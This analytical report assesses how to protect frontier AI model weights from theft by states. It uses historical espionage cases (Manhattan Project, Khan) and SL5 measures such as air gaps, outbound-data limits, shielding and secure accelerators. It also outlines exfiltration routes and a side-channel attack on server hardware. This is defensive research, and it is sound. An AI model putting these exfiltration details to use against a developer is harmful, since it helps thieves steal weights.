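|---|---|
| Nothing new | 42% |
| Closes all entry on the first day | 29% |
| Removes every intruder on the first day, but leaves entry as it was | 18% |
| Closes all entry on the first day and finds 80% of intruders in a search | 6% |
| Closes all entry three years before training | 6% |
| Closes all entry and removes every intruder on the first day | 0% |

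With these rates, a perfect search protects a one-year run better than a perfect lock. The lock becomes better only when training lasts longer than about twenty months, because new intruders then have more time to get in. A developer with three years to spare can get much of the benefit of a search by closing entry early and relying on ordinary detection, but one that starts late has to search.

The example understates the risk by assuming that every intruder is equally easy to find, when those who have lasted longest are probably the best hidden. If half of those inside on the first day instead faced eviction at a rate of 0.9 a year and the other half at 0.1, the average rate that day would still be 0.5. The chance that an intruder remained would be 19% after one year, close to the original 17%, but 9% after five years, compared with 2% in the original example. The example also covers only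 one attacker. If three states each had the same rates and acted independently, the chance that at least one was inside at a random moment would be 64%.

The 29% is also closer to an upper limit on the chance of theft than an estimate of it, because an intruder inside a company's network cannot necessarily read its weights. The hacker in OpenAI's forum, for example, could not reach the systems used to build models. If a developer divides its network well, an intruder may spend years in one part without stealing the weights. The true figure depends on how far an intruder can move from ordinary office systems toward the training cluster.

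Searching for intruders is also harder than the table suggests. After SolarWinds, CISA warned that removing the intruders from affected networks would be highly complex and challenging. An intruder with working logins looks much like an employee, and one who has been inside for two years may know the network better than a newly hired security team. If a search finds nobody, the developer can't easily tell whether it missed someone, and it would face this uncertainty just as training made the answer important.

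The alternative is to train on new machines, with software rebuilt from checked sources, new accounts, and no connection to the old network. The model is then never on the old network, so the developer does not have to find any intruders there before training. But SolarWinds' customers let intruders in by installing a genuine update, and any code, data or equipment that the developer brings into the new system could also compromise it. The developer has to check all of these before the first checkpoint exists, so the lead time must include this checking as well as buying the machines.

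## Espionage that reached weapons programmes before they succeeded

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the best evidence on how states steal from a project before it succeeds comes from older espionage cases whose archives have since opened. The fullest record concerns the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Nearly four years before the first bomb exploded, Soviet intelligence had a British report explaining that one was feasible.

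### From the MAUD report to the Soviet bomb

In July 1941 a British committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that producing it would take two or three years. (Enriched uranium has a higher share of uranium-235, the isotope that best sustains a chain reaction.) John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain, got the report to Moscow that October, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018).

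Moscow did nothing with the intelligence for about a year. German armies were closing in on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, distrusted the source. Cook explains in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria suspected a ploy to lure the country into expensive, fruitless research. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, who soon became its scientific head, saw the MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

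The most damaging spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He began working for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, in August 1941, a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. The date comes from *Yellow Notebook No.1* (Vassiliev, 2007), a translation of notes that Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took from the agency's files in the 1990s. Outsiders cannot check the notes against the files, but decrypted Soviet cables support many of them.

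Fuchs went to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists. In February 1944 he gave his first American material to the KGB, which had taken him over from the GRU. That August the Allies moved him to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing the bomb, so Moscow did not have to get an agent in itself. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurances about Fuchs without further inquiry, according to the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951).

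Soviet intelligence gained other sources inside the project in different ways. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on leave from Los Alamos, walked into a Soviet film distributor's New York office in October 1944 and asked to discuss a military matter. The director sent him to a journalist who worked with the KGB. The KGB recruited David Greenglass, an army machinist who made moulds for the bomb's explosive parts, through his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Oscar Seborer, an engineer, spied at Los Alamos between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The GRU trained George Koval and sent him to America in 1940 to study chemical weapons, but the US Army drafted him and assigned him to Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* also places him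 at a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, which made polonium for the bomb's trigger.

| Spy | Position | Start of help or access | Time before the first bomb test | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British project, then Los Alamos from August 1944 | Recruited August 1941 | 47 months (11 at Los Alamos) | 1950 |
| Cairncross | British government | MAUD report, by October 1941 | 45 months | 1979 |
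| Engelbert Broda | Cambridge laboratory receiving American reports | First detailed report, by December 1942 | 31 months | 2009 |
| Koval | Oak Ridge, then Dayton | At Oak Ridge from August 1944 | 11 months | 2007 |
| Hall | Los Alamos | Volunteered October 1944 | 9 months | 1995–96 |
| Greenglass | Los Alamos | Agreed by December 1944 | 7 months | 1950 |
| Seborer | Los Alamos | During 1944 | At least 6 months | 2019 |

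Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos just after the laboratory had learned that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another like a gun. Some of the plutonium splits spontaneously, which would start the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. The laboratory turned to implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can explode. Fuchs told Moscow about the spontaneous splitting and the implosion design, and gave it a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions.

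Soviet intelligence told Beria that the first test was expected on 10 July 1945, with a force of 5 kilotons of TNT. The test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July and released about 20 kilotons. Moscow therefore had a description of the implosion bomb before the people building it knew it would work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, which Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* treats as the end of the American monopoly. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviet designers, under pressure to be quick, had copied the American bomb.

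### How the spies came to light

American officials did not know how much information spies had stolen. The Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak to foreign spies. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports this conclusion from a page declassified seventy years later.

Venona, a US Army project to read Soviet cables, led investigators to Fuchs. The project began in February 1943 and later passed to the National Security Agency. Soviet clerks encrypted the cables with one-time pads, lists of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses them twice, but Moscow had issued some pages twice. In December 1946 an analyst read a two-year-old cable listing leading scientists on the bomb project, according to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019). Investigators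 identified Fuchs in the summer of 1949, about eight years after his recruitment and close to the date of the Soviet test.

Hall escaped prosecution even though a KGB cable of November 1944 had named him. The US Energy Department's history *The Venona Intercepts* (OSTI) explains that the government had little other evidence and would not reveal Venona in court. Moscow learned of Venona in 1949 through its British agent Kim Philby, but the US government did not officially confirm it to the public until 1995. *Secret messages that unmasked Stalin's spies* (Cathcart, 1996) describes reporters looking for Hall, by then 70 and very ill, outside his house in Cambridge.

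Congress's 1951 report named Fuchs, Greenglass and the scientists Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, but not Hall, Koval, Seborer or Broda. It stated that no known atomic spy had succeeded against the United States since mid-1946. But according to a Nuclear Museum profile, Hall continued to pass information after he moved to the University of Chicago, including information about the hydrogen bomb.

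The spying of May, a British physicist working in Canada, became public in 1946 because a Soviet cipher clerk defected. Counting him with the seven people in the table, only three of the eight were publicly exposed within ten years of starting to help. The true share may be lower, because some spies may never have been discovered. Two of the three exposures began with a defector or a broken Soviet cipher, and the third, that of Greenglass, followed from Fuchs's confession, so none began with the laboratory's own security. This is a small sample from one war, but it suggests that the absence of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none have occurred.

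### How much time the theft saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme range from almost none to a decade. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain from Fuchs's spying at one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated a gain of at least 18 months from the four people it named. It also quoted William Laurence, a New York Times science writer who had visited Los Alamos during the war, as believing that Fuchs's information had saved three to ten years. These were guesses by people who could not see Soviet records, made when the subject was politically charged.

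Holloway later used Soviet archives and interviews with scientists in the programme to study how much espionage had helped. He found that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book. This implies that espionage sped up the programme by two to three years. Soviet physicists had already calculated a critical mass for a bomb before Germany invaded in 1941, so they could understand what the spies sent and could have made progress without it.

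Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the theft saved even that much time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out that Soviet scientists laboriously checked the stolen information, partly because it might have been planted, and suggests that the theft may have reduced uncertainty more than it saved time. Checking a design is probably faster than inventing one, but the time saved also depends on what else the builders are waiting for.

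A bomb needs both a design and enough plutonium or enriched uranium, so it can't be ready until both are. Suppose the material takes four years and a home-grown design would take six. If stealing a design cuts the six years to three, the bomb can be ready two years sooner, not three, because the builders still have to wait for the material. If the home-grown design would have taken only four years, the theft saves no time.

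The Soviet programme struggled to get material. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get uranium. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but trouble with the first plutonium-producing reactor and with enrichment delayed it. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or searching for ore. A stolen bomb design could not replace that work. But Fuchs and others also sent information about enrichment plants and reactors, so espionage probably shortened M as well as D.

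Most of the evidence is consistent with espionage having saved the Soviet Union about two years. The Soviet Union tested an improved bomb of its own design in September 1951, a date within Holloway's range, though its builders had by then learned from the American design. The two years may have mattered, because some historians believe that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

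### What security cost Los Alamos

The project's security did hinder the spies. Guards and fences surrounded Los Alamos, censors read the mail, and staff needed permission for long trips. The KGB lost touch with Fuchs when he moved there. In November 1944 it learned from his sister that he had gone to New Mexico, not back to England, and its courier did not meet him until February 1945. Isolation kept the KGB from reaching Fuchs for about half of the eleven months between his arrival and the Trinity test, but he needed only a few meetings to pass on the bomb's design.

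General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. About 200,000 people took part in the Allied atomic effort, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred could have given Moscow sweeping information. The rule therefore worked for the vast majority of staff, though it did not stop Soviet intelligence from concentrating on the few who knew most.

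J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to relax the rule within the laboratory. Scientists could discuss problems across divisions and attend a regular colloquium on the whole project. That openness helped Fuchs, who had access to almost everything there, and even Greenglass learned far more than his job required.

Strict compartmentalisation also caused problems, two of which Richard Feynman described in *Los Alamos from Below*, a lecture about his time there as a young physicist. At Oak Ridge, workers who did not know what they were handling had stored enriched uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, and Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger. At Los Alamos, young soldiers running calculating machines had solved three problems in nine months without knowing their purpose. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine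 in three months, or nine times as many per month. They were also gaining experience and improving their methods, so secrecy cannot account for the whole difference.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the Manhattan Project, complained that compartmentalization delayed the bomb by preventing scientists from connecting what different groups knew. Groves thought it kept people working on their own tasks. The project's overall record can't settle the dispute, because there was no similar project under different rules to compare it with. But the Oak Ridge incident shows that withholding information can make a dangerous technology less safe.

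Careful screening would also have risked excluding people the project needed. Most of the American scientists believed they could not have finished in time without their British and Canadian colleagues, according to the congressional report. Army security officers wanted to keep Oppenheimer out because of his communist connections, but Groves overruled them in July 1943. The KGB's notes show that it tried to reach Oppenheimer, but the historians who have studied them most closely concluded that he never spied. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs for his politics might therefore also have excluded Oppenheimer, the project's director.

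### The contractor in Amsterdam

Three decades later, Pakistan found a route to nuclear weapons through a commercial supplier. The British, Dutch and West German governments had set up a consortium, Urenco, to enrich uranium for power stations. It used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotopes. In May 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did centrifuge work for Urenco's Dutch partner.

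India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Late that year, he spent 16 days at Urenco's Dutch plant in Almelo translating German centrifuge designs, although his clearance did not cover the most sensitive material. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned his superiors. FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975, and two months later he left for Pakistan with designs and a list of parts suppliers.

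Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the authorities had considered arresting Khan but let him go because the CIA wanted to watch him. If so, the authorities detected Khan's spying but did not prevent the loss. Pakistan still took until the early 1980s to produce weapons-grade uranium. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

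Urenco was still moving from pilot plants to commercial ones when Khan had access. Nobody there was building a bomb, which probably made the security seem adequate. The drawings were valuable, and so was the supplier list, which showed Pakistan where to buy parts it could not make.

A partner had also been the weak point during the war. Broda worked in a Cambridge laboratory that received American reports under an exchange agreement. In 1944 a colleague lent him the key to its library, and the KGB copied the key for him. In a plan that November, the KGB complained that most of its information about the American project was coming from England. Guarding American sites more closely would not have stopped the leak from Cambridge.

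### Secrets that held

A history of only successful spies would exaggerate how easily states steal secrets. The Manhattan Project largely hid its work from Germany and Japan. Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's nuclear research, was in British custody when he first heard the radio news of Hiroshima, and he did not believe it.

The KGB also had many failures in America. According to its 1944 plan, the New York office had recruited only one agent to spy on the atomic bomb project since that work began. The agent, a civil engineer code-named Persian, later turned down a job at Oak Ridge because he did not want to leave his comfortable apartment and had $20,000 invested in a summer hotel.

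Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for much longer. The technique lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the recipient can decrypt it, using a private key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ did not make the work public until 1997. Very few people knew, the computers of the time made the method hard to use, and outsiders had no reason to look for it.

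GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, but its lead in the mathematics lasted only a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced essentially Cocks's method the next year. The hydrogen bomb may be a similar case, since Holloway credits Soviet scientists with developing it independently. They tested a two-stage bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans.

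Secrets are easier to keep when few people know them, but some large secrets have held too. Around 9,000 people worked for Britain's wartime codebreaking organisation by 1945, most of them at Bletchley Park. Germany never realised that they were reading so many of its messages, and the British public did not learn the story until 1974. The secret did not hold against the Soviet Union, because Cairncross, a sympathiser, worked at Bletchley for a time and passed decrypted messages to Moscow. Germany had no comparable source there.

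These examples offer AI developers limited comfort. Few people knew about GCHQ's invention and its value was not obvious, while Germany did not know there was a codebreaking success to look for. Frontier developers advertise their models' abilities to customers and investors, so a foreign service knows which companies to target and roughly what it would gain. Historians may also overcount the secrets that were kept, because a secret appears to have been kept until someone finds the spy, which took about seventy years in Seborer's case.

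### How far the comparison with weights goes

People have recently been reading *Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, for parallels with AI. The LessWrong post *Notes on Dark Sun* draws parallels in the rivalry between states, leaks from leading laboratories and the shortage of computing power. The comparison supports the claim that states will try to steal a technology before anyone has proved that it works, but it is less useful for estimating how long the thief would need afterwards.

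Fuchs handed over the bomb's design in June 1945, and the Soviet Union still needed 50 months to test a copy. A state that stole finished weights would have the working product, and with enough accelerators installed it could run the model within days. In the earlier formula, a theft reduces D to almost nothing, while M is the time needed to get the chips, which may already be zero for a state with large data centres. The state could also test the stolen model immediately, without the checking that slowed Soviet scientists.

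Controlling the hardware might still delay wide use of a stolen model. Groves tried to control the supply of uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's known supplies of uranium and thorium. But the Soviet Union found large deposits in occupied Germany the following year. A state can't mine advanced chips, but it can buy, smuggle or rent some of them. Even a severe shortage would probably not stop a thief from running a few copies of the model.

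Model weights are harder to smuggle out than the bomb secrets Groves had to protect, because they are much larger. A physicist can carry a bomb design in memory. Hall's friend Saville Sax copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk, which dries invisibly, and burned the original. In all, Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, which at 3,000 characters a page is 30 megabytes of text. A one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, about 67,000 times as much.

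Nobody can memorise a model's weights, but a pocket-sized drive can hold them. Their size therefore helps only if the developer also limits access and outgoing traffic, so that researchers can use a model without holding a copy. Los Alamos had no equivalent safeguard, because Fuchs could betray the bomb by passing on what he had been told about it. The wartime cases are a closer guide to protecting training methods, which a researcher can also memorise.

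Stolen weights should also lose their value faster than a weapon design. The centrifuges Libya surrendered in 2003–04 derived from designs Khan had taken almost thirty years earlier, and those designs could still have helped it make a bomb. But an outdated model could still be dangerous if it were capable of, for example, helping to make a biological weapon.

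## How long secure buildings and chips take

An AI developer that expects spies to arrive as early as they did in the atomic bomb project needs to know how long its defences would take to put in place. The slowest are buildings that do not leak signals and chips that protect weights even from someone who controls the server. Any estimate has to start from a list of what the developer would need.

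### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give one such list in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft released in March as version 0.1. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch that protection on within six months of deciding to. Security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators helped with the draft. The named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

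The draft is a set of additions to a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This first version covers only long-lead items, which a developer must order, build or staff years before it needs them. The task force chose these because it thinks nobody can add them at short notice, and it has left most other controls for later versions.

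That reasoning is plausible, but it comes from a group that exists to get developers to start early. In *Security*, a conference talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) had already judged the effort "probably about three years late". The task force's host organisation also expects SL5 to arrive too late on the current path, after AI systems can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft gives almost no durations, so its central claim needs checking against figures from other sources.

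Developers have no official standard to build to yet. In July 2026, NIST put the SL5 draft on the agenda of a workshop, along with a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST's own draft from that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to later work. A developer that ordered a secure site today would therefore have to rely on a non-profit's first draft, and might have to change the design later.

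### The air gap and the limit on outgoing data

The task force wants developers to do their most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Staff would train models there and use them internally, but customers could not reach them. This suits a developer that gets most of a model's value from using it in its own research. The task force's main example is a company close to automating AI research.

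An air gap stops an intruder from working remotely, but staff can still carry an attack in by accident. The Stuxnet worm is thought to have reached Iran's isolated uranium centrifuges on a USB drive. Under the draft, all incoming data goes to a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's screening methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

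The network contains weight enclaves, the only places where systems may access the protected weights. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only programs that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers write and test code in the wider network, then send the finished programs to an enclave.

The wider network can cover several sites. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. If a state had a one-in-20 chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the chances were independent, it would have a one-in-400 chance of knowing flaws in both. The task force is still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a leading state.

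The last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It has to work even if nobody notices the intruder. An intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting, so the task force wants hardware that cannot send data faster than the limit. The limit must also cover every way out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists the main network, the separate network engineers use to manage the machines, and covert channels.

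The draft does not specify the speed limit because it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft should take. At two bytes per weight, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If a developer wants stealing it to take five years, or 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, the limit is about 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, a thief who first rounded each weight to half a byte would need about fifteen months.

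Limiting outgoing data to 100 kilobits per second also restricts the developer. A token of text takes up about four bytes before compression, so the limit allows about 3,100 tokens per second, enough for about 60 AI agents each writing 50 tokens per second. Ten thousand such agents would need 16 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could steal the full weights in under twelve days.

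The task force acknowledges that the limit on outgoing data only works if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. To reduce that output, it suggests deleting the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model would have to go inside the enclave. The limit should be planned at the design stage because it affects how much space, power and cooling the enclave needs.

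### Walls, shielding and doors

The building requirements draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which sets the US government's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). SCIFs are the rooms where people may handle highly classified intelligence.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a SCIF form one continuous barrier, with sound insulation and normally no windows. The barrier makes it hard to break in or plant a device, and the insulation stops outsiders from overhearing conversations. Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. After an alarm, guards have 5 minutes to respond if staff leave material out in the room and 15 if they lock it away. Every duct, pipe and cable has to cross the barrier without leaving a gap, which is much easier to plan before construction than to retrofit in a finished hall full of power and cooling equipment.

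A developer may not need every rule. The task force would choose rules based on whether the developer is protecting only its weights and encryption keys, or also protecting its research ideas and guarding its systems against sabotage. Sound insulation, for example, does more to protect ideas than weights, because ideas can be overheard in conversation.

TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against the stray signals that side-channel attacks read. It includes metal shielding that keeps radio signals in and power conditioning that keeps patterns off the supply line. The task force also bans all wireless devices. The shielding has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and adding it to an existing SCIF may cost more than rebuilding, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), written by lawyers who advise landlords and defence contractors. A rented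 data hall is unlikely to have this shielding already, because the Foundation for American Innovation reports that current data-centre standards rarely call for enough TEMPEST protection outside classified work.

The draft adds a second layer around the machines that hold the weights, requiring rack enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That leaves one ten-billionth of the original power. Because a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance in open space, this cuts the range at which someone could pick it up by a factor of 100,000, from a kilometre to a centimetre. The task force has not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. One rack of current AI hardware can draw more than 100 kilowatts, and the pipes and cables that bring power in and carry heat out must pass through the shield without letting signals escape,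 so engineers have to design the racks and the cooling together.

The draft requires hardened conduit with alarms for cables that leave the secure area, so that nobody can tap them undetected. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the task force wants it for all traffic from a weight enclave, in case an attacker can break the encryption. Builders have to plan the conduit's route before they lay foundations and close up walls.

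People enter through mantraps, small lobbies with two sets of doors that cannot be open at the same time. These stop intruders from following employees in and help stop staff from sharing passes. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could go in without an escort. Mantraps are simple to buy, but they take up floor space, and every entrance and exit needs one, including the door used to bring in the racks.

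Government builders also address security early. The US Navy's construction command begins a secure facility's formal approval, called accreditation, during planning and must finish it before the facility can operate (NAVFAC, 2022). Under Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL Engineering Standards Manual* (2026), project teams should seek security advice as early as possible in design.

The rules are changing. In May 2026 the US government withdrew a requirement for contractors to submit plans for upgrading their SCIFs, many with a target date of 2028. According to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a property firm's advice to contractors, a revised specification is coming and existing facilities may have to meet it. A developer therefore has some reason to wait for the new specification, but waiting delays the building. Allowing for thicker shielding than the current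 version requires could reduce the risk of building now.

### Security features in the chip

Accelerators normally get their data and instructions from a conventional computer called the host. An intruder who takes over the host can often read the accelerators' memory, where the weights are. The task force therefore wants accelerators that can protect the weights even if an intruder controls the host.

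| Feature | How it works | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | A key built in at the factory lets the chip prove its identity and show that its firmware is genuine | Substitute chips and altered firmware |
| Isolated memory | The accelerator itself blocks the host from reading protected regions | Copying by an intruder who controls the host |
| Encrypted links | Chips encrypt everything they send one another | Taps on the connections between chips |
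| Tamper protection | The chip detects physical interference and can erase its secrets | Probing by someone who can touch the hardware |

The weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to a region of memory, then decrypts the weights there and does its calculations. It encrypts any results before restoring the host's access. Since the weights have to be unencrypted during the calculations, tamper protection must cover the processing cores and their memory as well as the part of the chip that stores keys.

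Most of these features need their own circuits. Chip designers finalize the circuits at tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. After that, a manufacturer can update the firmware, but it cannot add a physical memory lock to a chip designed without one. Developers therefore have to tell chip makers what they want before the architecture is settled. The draft also asks developers to write the features into purchase contracts and to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

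Current chips have part of what the task force wants. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators can isolate memory and check code, but both functions depend on a secure area in the host's processor, so the accelerator does not control them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could read the memory traffic of Intel and AMD servers. They extracted the keys those processors use to prove that they are secure, and could use them to undermine NVIDIA's protection as well. The attack requires physical access to the server. A guarded building makes that access difficult to get, but a bribed technician may already have it.

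An attacker could also combine approved operations to get data out, even if each is harmless alone. One defense, used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, is to have the firmware check that operations run in an approved order and let the accelerator control its own memory. Another is to merge operations into larger programs that the developer has checked for leaks. This could work without the chip maker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated. The task force does not yet know whether either method suits the full range of training and research work.

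Some of the hardware still needs basic development. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes public funding to bring protection against physical and side-channel attacks on AI clusters to at least level 5 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. At that level, a technology works in a realistic test setting but is not yet a product. Nevo also says the US government has anti-tamper technology that it has been reluctant to share, so some of the work may be getting permission to use it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked hardware protection of running AI systems fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Both are listed as things to develop, which suggests that AI developers cannot simply buy them.

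### How long the items take

Nobody has published a schedule for a finished SL5 site, so the best figures come from ordinary SCIFs and data centres. Most of the SCIF figures come from firms that build, lease or advise on secure space, and these firms benefit when customers start early.

Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) estimates that accreditation takes six to 18 months for most SCIFs, after planning and construction. Stolley and colleagues give 12 to 18 months. The highest estimate, from Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, is 24 to 36 months, which reflects the stricter rules of 2025. Cushman & Wakefield estimate 12 to 24 months "or longer" for planning, construction and accreditation together. The figures conflict partly because accreditation begins during planning, so the stages overlap, and partly because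 agencies work at different speeds. For example, reviews by the Defense Intelligence Agency can take up to seven months, according to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*.

Waiting for parts can also delay a project. Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play* warns that soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive and advises ordering them before the design is final.

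The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wider range from Epoch's data, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site to a gigawatt in 12 months. Epoch AI counts from when builders begin to clear land, so its figures leave out the time needed to choose a site, design it and secure power.

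| Item | Published time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundproof doors and power filters | Up to 1 year | Order to delivery | Bryan Construction |
| SCIF accreditation | 6–18 months | Approval only | Plante Moran |
| SCIF accreditation | 12–18 months | Approval only | Stolley and colleagues |
| SCIF accreditation | 24–36 months | Approval under the 2025 rules | Area Development |
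| Complete SCIF | 12–24 months or longer | Planning, construction and approval | Cushman & Wakefield |
| Large AI data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Start of construction to operation | GlobeSt |
| Security features in a new accelerator | "Years" | Development by the chip maker | Thiergart and colleagues |

The accreditation figures may overstate the wait for an AI developer. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, so the developer doesn't have to wait for government approval. But the task force is unsure how much assurance self-approval provides, and a developer that wanted classified help from the government might need official accreditation anyway.

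In other ways the figures probably understate the time. A SCIF is usually a workspace, and a shielded hall with thousands of accelerators is much harder to build. The US Department of War announced in September 2026 that it would deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs, because fixed ones take so much time and money (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*). The mobile ones could give researchers a secure room, but they could not house a training cluster. For small companies and universities, even an ordinary classified facility is a "multiyear endeavor", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*.

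Fast construction also leaves little time for late orders. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a data centre takes about 150 days after the roof is finished. If a developer waited until then to order a door with a one-year delivery time, the rest of the hall would be ready about seven months before the door arrived.

Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state, and recommends building a small prototype before any full-scale site. Building the prototype and then the full site would take roughly two to five and a half years if the prototype took as long as a SCIF and the full site as long as a large data centre. A developer could save time by starting the full site before finishing the prototype, but would risk repeating the prototype's mistakes on a much larger scale.

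Encryption devices should be quicker to get. The draft requires devices that meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. If two suppliers already sell certified devices that are fast enough, the developer only has to wait for delivery. If not, a supplier must send a new design to a testing laboratory and then to NIST, which has often taken more than a year. Government contractors can also use devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard.

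### The item that sets the date

A developer that wants a new chip feature has to wait for the next generation that is still open to changes. If a chip maker stops accepting new features f years before a chip goes on sale and releases a new generation every c years, a developer that asks at a random moment will wait between f and f + c years, or f + c/2 on average. NVIDIA announced its Hopper generation in March 2022 and Blackwell two years later, and has since aimed for a new generation every year. If f is two years, which is only a guess, the wait is two to three years with yearly releases and two to four with releases every other year. After that, the first chips still have to reach the developer in large numbers.

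Chips can be ready sooner than buildings. Google designed, built and deployed its first in-house AI chip in 15 months, although that chip was far simpler than a modern accelerator and could only run models that had already been trained. A company that designs its own accelerators can decide for itself which security features to include.

For most developers, the accelerator probably determines the overall lead time. A company with enough money can start a building when it likes, pay for faster construction and approve the result itself. But it cannot make a chip maker add circuits that other customers may not want to pay for, and if the chip maker refuses, the wait could be indefinite. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5. If a prototype came first, the building could still take longer than the chip.

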